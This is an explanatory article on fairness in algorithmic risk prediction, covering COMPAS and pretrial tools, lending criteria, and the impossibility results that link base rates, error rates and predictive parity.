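The correction removes only reoffenders, so it cannot change the false positive rates, which are calculated among people who did not reoffend. It could have changed the false negative rates, but the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others. COMPAS had rated 62% of them higher-risk, compared with 63% of the reoffenders who belonged in the data.

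The correction does change Northpointe's figures, because removing reoffenders from the data raises the share of higher-risk labels that are wrong. Among defendants with the label, the share who did not reoffend rises from 37% to about 45% for Black defendants and from 41% to about 51% for white defendants. The label is still more reliable for Black defendants than for white ones, so the reasoning in Northpointe's reply holds. But judges had less reason to rely on the label for any defendant than either side had realised. Barenstein points out that Northpointe's analysts used the same data and missed the mistake.

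The correction also lowers the number of missed reoffenders, to about 12 in every 100 Black defendants and 15 in every 100 white defendants. The gap is smaller than in the original data, but the number is still higher for white defendants.

### When a wrong label becomes a wrong decision

A false positive harms a defendant only if somebody acts on it. Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but judges may ignore a score.

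A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate their risk of missing court, of new crime and of new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail, a deposit that the person must pay to go free. The researchers gave the court the PSA in randomly selected cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues, in *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*, found that it moved decisions only modestly towards its recommendations.

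Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from the trial to test whether the tool made the decisions more accurate. In 943 cases where the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it 30% of the time. When they differed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. It recommended cash bail in 195 cases where the judge required only a signature, and only a signature in 89 cases where the judge required cash bail. In cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the decision differed from it 24% of the time.

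Random assignment lets researchers compare the accuracy of the judge's decisions with and without the PSA, despite the selective labels problem. Nobody knows what defendants given bail would have done if the judge had released them without it, but cases with and without the PSA should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge releases more of these people on a signature in one set of cases, the judge must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer of them. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in total errors between the two sets, even though the number of errors in each remains unknown.

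By this method, the PSA did not improve the judge's accuracy. Following its recommendations automatically would have done worse for two of the three outcomes, missed court dates and violent crime, and tended to produce more false positives. In this trial, the judge's discretion protected some defendants from the tool's errors.

The evidence on race from this trial is less secure. The first version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (March 2024) reported that the AI recommended unnecessary cash bail for non-white arrestees more often than for white ones. The abstract of the October version no longer includes this finding. Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of lost liberty, since some defendants pay it and go home.

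A wrong high-risk label can still count against a prisoner after staff override it. In Catalonia, staff must assess a prisoner's risk before final release, using a tool called RisCanvi. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then used the original score as grounds for opposing release.

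If courts detained everyone with a positive prediction, the number of needless detentions would depend heavily on how common the predicted crime is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses the COMPAS data to project this for violent crime. At the 17.3% base rate in its Broward data, a court would detain 2.1 defendants for each offence prevented, but base rates of 2% to 5% are more typical for violent felony arrests before trial. At 5%, the court would detain 5.5 defendants per offence prevented, and at 2% it would detain 12.5, of whom more than 11 would not have committed the crime. The projection assumes that the tool separates risky from safe defendants as well at these lower base rates as it did in Broward.

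### Risk tools in use in 2025 and 2026

The PSA is the most widely used pretrial risk tool in the United States. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports that hundreds of localities in at least 26 states have adopted it. Pennington County began using it in 2018, partly to reduce the number of Native American people in its jail. Native American people make up about 10% of the county's population and about half of its jail population.

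Zottola and colleagues examined 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021 and found that the PSA predicted both missed court dates and new arrests better for white people than for Native American people. The scores for missed court dates were so weak, and so uneven between groups, that the researchers advised the county not to use them when setting release conditions.

These results measure how well the scores distinguish people who fail from people who do not, rather than false positive or false negative rates. A lower result for Native American people means that the scores generally give a worse trade-off between the two errors for them. It does not show whether the extra errors are needless detentions or missed offenders, so the county cannot tell from it which of the two fairness criteria to worry about.

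Zottola and colleagues reviewed earlier validations of the PSA and found no consistent racial pattern, so the Pennington result does not show that the PSA predicts worse for minorities everywhere. In Kentucky, the PSA predicted missed court dates better for white people. In Thurston County, Washington, its predictions of new arrests earned a higher rating for people of color than for white people.

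New Mexico has the PSA in 12 of its 13 judicial districts, but its latest statewide study could not compare racial groups. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) analysed 10,872 felony cases from two districts and found that race and ethnicity data were missing for 64.6% of their sample. Even in the highest risk category, about 60% of released defendants had no new arrest or charge before their case ended. If courts had detained everyone in that category, and the same rate held for all of them, about 60% of the detentions would have been false positives.

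Both studies also leave out the defendants with the most to lose from a false positive. Zottola and colleagues included only people released without bail, and Severson and colleagues excluded anyone who stayed in custody until their case ended. These exclusions are reasonable because a person in jail has little chance to miss court or commit a new crime in the community. But they mean that neither study includes people whom a court wrongly kept in jail throughout their case.

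## Lending: who is harmed by each error

In lending, the error that harms the applicant is refusing credit to someone who would have repaid. This is a false negative when "will repay" is the positive class, so equal opportunity is the criterion that protects creditworthy applicants.

A refused applicant may still find credit elsewhere at a higher price. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, cite average interest rates on new-car loans of 9.83% for borrowers with "near prime" credit scores and 6.87% for those one band higher. On a $20,000 loan over five years, the difference is $1,708. They also report that 6.9% of Black adults and 2.3% of white adults had a payday loan (a small, expensive short-term loan) in their household in the past year. These figures do not show how many of those borrowers a bank had wrongly refused.

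The same refusal can also harm one applicant more than another. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, argues that refusing a poor applicant who would repay is worse than refusing a rich one, because an extra dollar matters more to someone with less money. If so, equal false negative rates harm the poorer group more, and fairness requires a lower rate for that group. Ramnarayan proposes weighting each wrongful refusal according to the applicant's income, which requires an estimate of how much harm a refusal does at each income level.

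A false positive is a loan that ends in default, which costs the lender part of its money. The lender chooses its own risks and charges interest for them, whereas the victim of a crime committed by a wrongly released defendant had no part in the decision to release.

Lending to someone who defaults can harm the borrower as well as the lender. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) note in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that a refused application may lower a credit score slightly, but a default lowers it much more. A borrower who defaults gets the loan they wanted but then has more trouble getting the next one.

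### Does predictive equality protect the lender or the borrower?

In lending, predictive equality means approving the same share of future defaulters in every group. This does not protect the lender, whose losses depend on how many defaulters it lends to and how much they owe. A lender that approves 5% of future defaulters in one group and 15% in another could satisfy the criterion by approving more defaulters in the first group.

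Equal false positive rates are easier to justify as a protection for borrowers. Suppose a lender approves almost everyone in one neighbourhood without checking whether they can afford the payments, but screens applicants carefully elsewhere. Many people in that neighbourhood end up with debts they cannot pay and a damaged credit record. Under equal opportunity, the neighbourhood would wrongly seem to be getting favourable treatment, because a lender that approves nearly everyone also approves nearly all the repayers. Comparing false positive rates would reveal the careless lending.

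Even so, predictive equality is a weak safeguard against reckless lending, because a lender can satisfy it by approving the same high share of future defaulters in every group. As with missed reoffenders, equal rates can also produce unequal numbers of defaults. If a lender approves 20% of future defaulters in both groups, but 10% of one group and 30% of the other would default, the first group has two defaults per 100 applicants and the second has six. Unequal rates can also produce equal numbers of defaults, as in the earlier example, where the false positive rates were 30% and 15% but both groups had 60 defaults per 1,000 applicants. A regulator worried about reckless lending would learn more from the number of defaults per 100 applicants than from false positive rates.

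Some people without technical training find predictive equality appealing. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants designed their own fairness tests for a credit model. One devised a version of predictive equality for shorter loans, under which foreign workers with bad credit would be as likely to get a good rating as other workers with bad credit. Three participants used the false negative rate instead, to protect people with good credit. They did not compare groups, so they were asking for fewer wrongful refusals overall, which equal opportunity does not guarantee.

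### People who repay but have low scores

Lenders usually have no repayment record for applicants they refused, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out, so few studies can measure wrongful refusals directly. Bakker and colleagues come close by using credit bureau records, which cover people whether or not a particular lender approved them. They linked these records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans and checked who later fell at least 90 days behind on any debt.

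Among people who stayed out of such trouble for the next four years, Black people had credit scores 71 points lower on average than white people. People whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes scored about 76 points lower than those whose parents were in the top fifth. Both gaps are wider than the near-prime band, which spans 60 points. A lender that uses one cutoff for everyone is therefore likely to refuse a larger share of the Black applicants who would have repaid than of the white applicants who would have. The size of that difference depends on the cutoff and on what else the lender considers.

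Part of the 71-point gap reflects payments people missed before the score was taken. Among those with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, the gap in 2012 scores was about 13 points. The gap is wider for young people. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), a summary of the research for the Minneapolis Fed, puts it at more than 30 points at age 25 among people with spotless records. The scoring formula cannot use race, so Bakker and colleagues infer that these people must differ in other ways that affect the score, such as how much of their credit limit they use or how old their accounts are.

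There is little evidence on newer kinds of credit model. *MASCA* (2025) describes a credit assessor built from several language-model agents. Changing applicants' gender from male to female, with everything else the same, changed the decision in 14 of 115 cases and reduced accuracy from 65% to 58%. The drop in accuracy does not show whether the additional mistakes were wrongful refusals, and the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

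### What each criterion costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules. They compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people, and counted a person as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

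The imagined lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of repaying. This figure comes from a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, at which 18% of people default on some account. Among 100 borrowers at the break-even point, the profit on 82 good loans must cover the losses on 18 bad ones. Each bad loan therefore loses 82/18, or about 4.6, times what a good loan earns, so a false positive costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as a false negative.

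| Lending rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Set each group's threshold where 82% of that group repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | Use one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of repayers in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approve the same share of repayers, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
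| Equal approval rates | Approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule barely reduces the lender's profit, but Black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian people who would. Equal opportunity removes this gap and reduces profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under equal approval rates.

Equalized odds costs 19.8%, almost three times as much as equal opportunity, because the scores predict default better for white people than for the other groups, so the white ROC curve is higher. Suppose that to approve 80% of repayers, a lender has to approve 20% of defaulters in a well-predicted group and 40% in a poorly predicted one. Equal opportunity allows this, but equalized odds requires the lender to approve the same share of defaulters in both groups. The lender cannot get below 40% in the second group without refusing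 more of its repayers, so it must either approve twice as many defaulters in the first group or refuse more repayers in both.

If the well-predicted group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 would repay, approving twice as many defaulters adds 20 bad loans and no good ones. The lender's earnings from this group fall from about 629 to 538 times the profit on one good loan. To reach the required rates, the lender may have to set two thresholds for a group, approve everyone above the higher one, refuse everyone below the lower one, and decide by lottery in between.

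The lender must therefore predict repayment as badly for every group as it does for the group it predicts worst. In the credit-score study, this also made lending more cautious, so loans became slightly harder to get for people in all groups who would repay them.

The profit figures illustrate how the rules differ better than they estimate a real lender's costs. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because the higher default rate makes the contrast between equal opportunity and equalized odds clearer. They note that an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a new loan.

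### Who pays for the uncertainty?

Hardt and colleagues also defend equal opportunity by asking who should bear the harm when a score predicts badly. A lender that only maximises profit will refuse many creditworthy applicants from a poorly predicted group because it cannot tell them from those who would default. The uncertainty harms these creditworthy applicants, although they cannot improve the score's accuracy. If the group is small, the lender has little reason to improve it either.

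Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of repayers in every group, including one whose repayment it predicts poorly. Because the lender still cannot tell that group's repayers from its defaulters, it also approves more defaulters and loses money on them. The lender now bears this cost and can reduce it by collecting better data. Equalized odds creates an even stronger incentive to do so, because poor predictions for one small group limit how accurately the lender can classify applicants in every group.

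This argument's weak point is its assumption that the lender pays. Equal opportunity only requires the groups' false negative rates to match, and a lender can do this by lowering the threshold for one group, raising it for the other, or both. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that, for a close variant of equal opportunity, giving more weight to equality never raises the threshold for the disadvantaged group and never lowers it for the advantaged one.

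A lender that wants to protect its profit will usually move both thresholds. It earns almost nothing from people just above the old threshold, so refusing them barely reduces its profit. But in the credit-score study, about 82 of every 100 people at that threshold would repay. These newly refused applicants bear part of the harm, and they are no more able to improve the lender's predictions than the people it used to refuse.

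Valdrighi and colleagues also study a goal that would avoid this. Inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, the goal is to reduce the burden on whichever group is worst off instead of closing the gap between groups. In their model, pursuing it never lowers any group's approval rate. It suits the argument about uncertainty better than equal opportunity does, although it may leave a gap.

Errors can also harm borrowers through the interest rate, which the credit-score study leaves out. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019, with fully automated approval and pricing. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have earned similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white,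 Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

Coots and colleagues trace these gaps at least partly to prediction errors. They rebuilt the platform's risk model from the same data and found that it overestimated women's risk and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Some of the model's errors therefore raised women's interest rates. The audit shows that a lender's prediction errors can affect the prices its customers pay, but it cannot show who would pay for errors under equal opportunity, because the platform was not trying to satisfy that criterion.

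The other half of the argument is that the lender can invest in better prediction, but better prediction does not always help the disadvantaged group. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, which US law forbids lenders to do, its estimates became accurate for every group. With that model, approvals of Black applicants would fall by three percentage points, and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. Bakker and colleagues found a similar pattern in credit scores. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on a debt within four years. They estimate that taking account of race would widen the average gap between the two groups' scores from about 100 points to about 130.

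These findings weaken the argument less than they seem to. Adding race and gender corrected the average for each group but hardly improved the model's ability to tell repayers from defaulters, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A lender under equal opportunity already sets a separate threshold for each group, so it gains little from correcting a group's average. It can cut its losses only by learning more about individuals within the group, the kind of investment Hardt and colleagues want to encourage.

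Such information may not be available at a reasonable price. Bakker and colleagues found that more than a decade of income data, including income after the score was taken, explained only 20% of the racial gap in repayment among people with the same score. Income might still help separate repayers from defaulters within each group, but the result suggests that some of what determines repayment is hard for a lender to observe.

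Equal opportunity helps creditworthy applicants in a poorly predicted group. The lender and other borrowers share the cost, and the lender will pass on more of it if it can easily raise prices or refuse marginal customers.

### When more loans lower a group's scores

A fairness rule can harm the people it is meant to help if the additional loans go to borrowers who default. Liu and colleagues model how a lender's decisions affect applicants' credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises the score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused leaves it unchanged.

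With these numbers, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. At 70%, the expected change is 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 150, a gain of 7.5 points. At 50%, it is a loss of 37.5 points. The lender is more cautious. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at 80%.

| Chance of repaying | Lender's expected result | Borrower's expected score |
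|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Profit | Rises |
| Between 67% and 80% | Loss | Rises |
| Below 67% | Loss | Falls |

A lender that maximises profit stops at 80% and turns away people in the middle row, who would have gained on average. A fairness rule that extends lending to them raises the group's average score. If the rule pushes lending below 67%, each further loan lowers that average, and enough of these loans leave the group with a lower average score than before it borrowed.

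Liu and colleagues prove that both equal approval rates and equal opportunity can lead a lender to lend this much. The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population, because the lender then loses less by lending too much to that group than by refusing profitable customers in the larger one.

Equal opportunity can also fail in the opposite direction, by reducing lending to the disadvantaged group. In an invented example, a lender breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, and it considers two groups of 100 people. In group A, 40 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 60 have a 10% chance. In group B, 60 people have a 90% chance and 40 have a 60% chance. The lender approves only the people with a 90% chance, so it approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B.

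The lender approves 36 of the 42 expected repayers in group A (86%) but only 54 of the 78 in group B (69%), even though group A looks like the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity requires these shares to be equal, and the cheapest way to equalize them is to refuse about eight of the 40 good applicants in group A. The rule thus takes loans away from the group that already has fewer, because nearly all of that group's repayers are easy to identify.

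Liu and colleagues ran a simulation with the same 2003 credit scores, limited to Black and white people, to see which of these outcomes is realistic. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity did not lower it and had an effect similar to that of maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was so cautious that none of the rules lowered the group's average score.

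This result favours equal opportunity over equal approval rates, but it depends on the assumed gain of 75 points and loss of 150. The model also covers only one round of lending and measures borrowers' welfare by their average credit score. A borrower who uses a loan to buy a car and get to work may be better off even if they later default.

If the aim is to raise a group's scores, Liu and colleagues suggest directly choosing the loans that raise the group's average score most within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers. It also gives up the comparison with the other group, which is the purpose of equal opportunity.

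Valdrighi and colleagues use a similar model to ask whether fairness still costs the lender money once borrowers return for another loan. Some of the people just below the break-even point will repay, improve their scores and come back as better customers. Under certain conditions, these later gains outweigh the initial losses from a fairer policy. An experiment on the 2003 data measured fairness by each group's refusal rate. In it, policies that gave fairness little or no weight did worse than some fairer alternative. The 7.2% cost of equal opportunity in the original study covers only the first round, so it may overstate the cost over time.

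However, a gain for the lender does not prove that borrowers gained. When borrowers default, their scores fall, and the lender can more easily identify them as bad risks. It then makes fewer mistakes about them, so if it counts both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals as losses, its results can improve because of the defaults.

Counting wrongful refusals over time can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a refusal damages people's finances more than a default would, for example because they lose a business that a loan would have saved. Some of them will be unable to repay a loan when they next apply, so refusing them again no longer counts as an error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender could then reduce the share of a group that it wrongly refuses by refusing more of its members.

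## Why equal error rates conflict with equally reliable predictions

ProPublica objected that COMPAS had unequal error rates across races, and Northpointe replied that the tool's labels were about equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova showed, with a few lines of algebra, that when base rates differ, no tool can have both equal error rates and equally reliable labels, except in a few special cases.

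### Deriving the identity

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have a positive outcome and (1 − p)N have a negative one.

1. The tool finds a share 1 − FNR of the people with a positive outcome, so the number of true positives is TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. If the PPV is 60%, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones. In general, FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. By definition, FPR = FP/[(1 − p)N].

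Putting the first two lines into the third makes N cancel and gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

The first factor is the odds of a positive outcome, which in recidivism is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are equal, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. For its size, the group with the higher base rate has more true positives and, at the same PPV, more false positives. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them are false positives.

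The conflict disappears if the tool finds no true positives at all, or if its positive predictions are never wrong. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) give an example of the second case in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Two of the three people in one group have the predicted property, and so do two of the four in another. The tool flags one of those two people in each group and nobody else. In both groups, the PPV is 100%, the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 50%, even though the base rates are 67% and 50%. Tools that predict human behaviour rarely avoid every false positive.

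### The identity in Broward County

We can check the formula with ProPublica's counts. The last column is a hypothetical in which white defendants keep their actual base rate but have the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | White defendants, with the Black group's PPV and FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
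| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.588 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 0.720 |
| FPR (the product) | 44.8% | 23.5% | 27.5% |

In the hypothetical case, a higher-risk label is equally reliable for both races, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet 45% of Black defendants who do not reoffend would still get the label, compared with 27.5% of white defendants who do not reoffend. The difference in base rates alone produces this gap.

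The actual false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63, and the lower false negative rate for Black defendants contributes 1.38. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants contributes 0.85, which lowers the ratio.

Barenstein's correction, which removed the surplus reoffenders from the data, doesn't weaken the point. It lowers both base rates but raises the ratio of the odds to about 1.73, and the hypothetical false positive rate for white defendants becomes about 26%.

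A more accurate tool would narrow the percentage-point gap between the false positive rates. With a PPV of 90% and the same false negative rate of 28%, these rates would be about 8.5% and 5.2%. Their ratio would still be 1.63, but the disparity would harm far fewer people.

### Equalizing one error rate and letting the other differ

The identity rules out having all three equalities at once, but it allows any two. Defrance and De Bie confirm that either error-rate criterion is compatible with predictive parity. The difference in base rates then appears in the other error rate. With the PPV at 63% for both races in Broward, the options look like this:

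| Held equal, along with the PPV | FPR, Black | FPR, white | FNR, Black | FNR, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, at 28% | 44.8% | 27.5% | 28% | 28% |
| False positive rate, at 23.5% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 62% | 39% |

In the second row, the tool satisfies predictive equality but misses 62% of Black reoffenders. If Huq is right about violent crime, their victims would often be Black too.

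The common false positive rate also can't be set at 44.8%, the actual rate for Black defendants, because at a PPV of 63% the tool would have to flag 117% of white reoffenders.

In lending, the leftover difference is easier to accept. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants from each group, the lender approves 90% of repayers in both groups, and 92% of the applicants it approves in group A repay, compared with 90% in group B. If the lender could identify 15 of the 60 defaulters it approves in group B and reject them, these repayment figures would be equal. Repayers would still have equal chances of approval. Only the false positive rates would differ, at 30% in group A and 11% in group B, and that difference would affect only people who default. Garg and colleagues warn, however, that this gap may be too large to accept when base rates are far apart.

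Even this limited compatibility requires only the higher-risk label to be equally reliable. A judge also relies on the low-risk label, and may want it to be equally reliable for both races. Among Black defendants in Broward, 63% of those labeled higher-risk and 35% of those labeled low-risk reoffended. If the same rates held for white defendants, only about 16% of them could be labeled higher-risk, because their base rate of 39% would have to be a weighted average of 63% and 35%. Their false positive rate would then be about 10% and their false negative rate about 75%, both further from the rates for Black defendants than the actual white rates are. Defrance and De Bie find that when both labels are equally reliable, neither error rate can be equal across groups with different base rates, except in trivial cases.

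### The same conflict in risk scores

The conflict does not come from turning scores into labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, the frequency of the outcome matches the score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people with a negative outcome have the same average score in each group.
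- **Balance for the positive class:** people with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. According to the theorem, all three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration. If ten people have a score of 0.6, their scores add up to 6, and six of them have a positive outcome. Over a whole group, the scores therefore add up to the number of people with a positive outcome. Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average for people with a positive one. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

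x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. With Broward's base rates, the odds in Chouldechova's identity are 1.059 for one group and 0.649 for the other, so x would have to equal both 1.059 × (1 − y) and 0.649 × (1 − y). This is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that every reoffender has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. One solution is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish between individuals. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a human expert's probability estimates as much as to software.

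*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) shows which way the error rates will differ in many practical cases. Suppose scores are calibrated, and higher scores are increasingly common in one group relative to the other. Any single threshold that splits both groups then gives the group with the higher base rate a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, so predictive equality and equal opportunity both fail. COMPAS scores for Black and white defendants roughly fit this pattern.

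Camp also works out a minimum size for the gaps. With Broward's base rates, either the white false negative rate must be at least 1.31 times the Black one, or the Black false positive rate must be at least 1.25 times the white one. COMPAS exceeded both minimums, with ratios of 1.7 and 1.9.

### Can a weaker version of calibration help?

Calibration is a strict condition, and several philosophers have looked for a weaker one compatible with equal error rates. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) examine a condition that applies only to groups' average scores. If one group's base rate is ten points higher than another's, its average score must also be ten points higher. A score that overstates everybody's risk by the same amount would pass. They prove that even this condition conflicts with the two balance conditions, with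 the same two exceptions.

Nielsen and Stewart do find a condition compatible with equal error rates, which they call spanning. It requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. This rules out a tool that rates every member of a group as riskier than the group's average, but little else. In their simplest example, everyone with a positive outcome has a score of 2/3 and everyone else has 1/3. Anyone who noticed this could predict every outcome, so the example shows that the conditions can hold together, but not how well a realistic tool could do.

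Stewart and colleagues also mention a different approach, by Reich and Vijaykumar, which requires the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. A judge can then take the score at face value. But Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions, so their PPVs must differ between groups.

### How much does a small tolerance help?

Auditors with limited data can't confirm that two rates are exactly equal, and most would accept a small difference. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if all three of their conditions nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The theorem doesn't settle how near is near enough, and a tolerance of a few percentage points might allow predictions that are far from perfect and base rates that differ substantially.

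Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that two groups with different base rates can have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs. They counted the combinations of these measures for which the groups differed by no more than a chosen tolerance on each. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the base rates in Broward differ by 12 points.

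Yet even a five-point tolerance on each measure would not give COMPAS both similar error rates and similarly reliable predictions at the threshold ProPublica used. If the figures for Black defendants stayed the same and the whole tolerance went toward raising the white false positive rate, the white PPV would be five points lower than the Black PPV, and the share of reoffenders correctly flagged would be five points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. The white false positive rate would then be 36%, still almost nine points below the Black rate.

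A tool that flags fewer people can have closer error rates with the same PPVs. If it flagged 40% of Black reoffenders and 45% of white ones, the false positive rates would be 25% for Black defendants and 21% for white defendants. The arithmetic permits this combination, but a real tool may not achieve it. When ProPublica raised the COMPAS threshold to 8, the false positive rates were still 11 points apart.

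Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. They asked whether one could select a given share of the people, with 30% of the selections being mistakes, and keep the three measures close enough across groups. For employment in New York, where base rates by race ranged from 42% to 50%, a solution existed whatever share they selected. For one outcome in Ukraine's school-leaving exams, where base rates were 11% for male students and 4% for female students, they found none. The gap in the exam data is smaller in percentage points, but the odds differ by a factor of 2.7, and Chouldechova's identity depends on the odds.

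These searches used people's actual outcomes to decide whom to select, so they show only that a suitable selection exists. Building a model that finds it before the outcomes are known is much harder.

### Moving unfairness around

If some inequality must remain, one would like to know how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an answer that covers four gaps between groups: in the false positive rate, the true positive rate, the PPV and the false omission rate (the share of negative predictions that are wrong). They multiply each gap by a weight that is larger where both groups are well represented. The weights on the two error-rate gaps also grow with the difference in outcomes between people with positive and negative predictions. The weighted gaps then add up to

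mean squared error × (one group's share of the people with a positive outcome − its share of the people with a negative outcome).

The mean squared error measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes. Each label is treated as a score equal to the share of all people with that label who had the outcome. In ProPublica's table, Black defendants are 66% of those who reoffended and 55% of those who did not. The gaps in the reliability of the two labels make up 44% of the total, and the gaps in the two error rates the other 56%.

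An adjustment that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can therefore only shift the total from some gaps to others, while more accurate predictions reduce the total. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, reducing one gap tended to widen another, and the total grew because the predictions became less accurate.

But the total is a poor measure of a tool's unfairness. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a tool could have a small total while harming one group through false positives and the other through false negatives. The weights also don't reflect how much harm each error does.

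### When people respond to the classifier

All these results treat the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead model people who choose their behaviour knowing how an institution will judge them. A taxpayer, for example, chooses whether to declare all their income. "Positive" here means compliant, and a positive prediction brings a favourable decision, such as no audit.

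Suppose the favourable decision is worth r to a person, and complying costs them c. They receive the decision with probability TPR if they comply and FPR if they don't. They will therefore comply if

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

One argument for making both error rates equal across groups is that everyone then has the same incentive to comply, provided the decision is worth the same to each group. If the tax office audits a group's honest members almost as often as its dishonest ones, its members gain very little by being honest. Predictive parity does not guarantee equal incentives.

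In a related result cited by Penn and Patty, Jung and colleagues (2020) show that if the evidence about people's behaviour is equally good in every group, the rule that produces the most compliance also has equal error rates across groups. That rule makes TPR − FPR as large as possible, and when the evidence is equally good, the same rule does this in every group. If the evidence about one group is worse, equalizing the error rates would weaken the incentive to comply in the other.

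Only the difference between the TPR and the FPR affects the incentive to comply. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% in one group, and 70% and 20% in another, gives both groups the same incentive but fails both criteria. COMPAS comes close to this pattern. Among Black defendants, reoffenders were 27 percentage points more likely than non-reoffenders to have the higher-risk label, and among white defendants the difference was 29 points. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since defendants got the label before they reoffended or stayed out of trouble. Equalizing just one error rate does not equalize incentives unless the other happens to be equal too, so the argument supports neither predictive equality nor equal opportunity on its own.

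Equal incentives also do not guarantee equal base rates, because complying may be harder for one group. Penn and Patty prove that an institution can equalize the base rates by first equalizing the error rates and then making the decision worth more to one group. Once the base rates match, equal error rates also produce predictive parity, so the conflict Chouldechova identified no longer arises.

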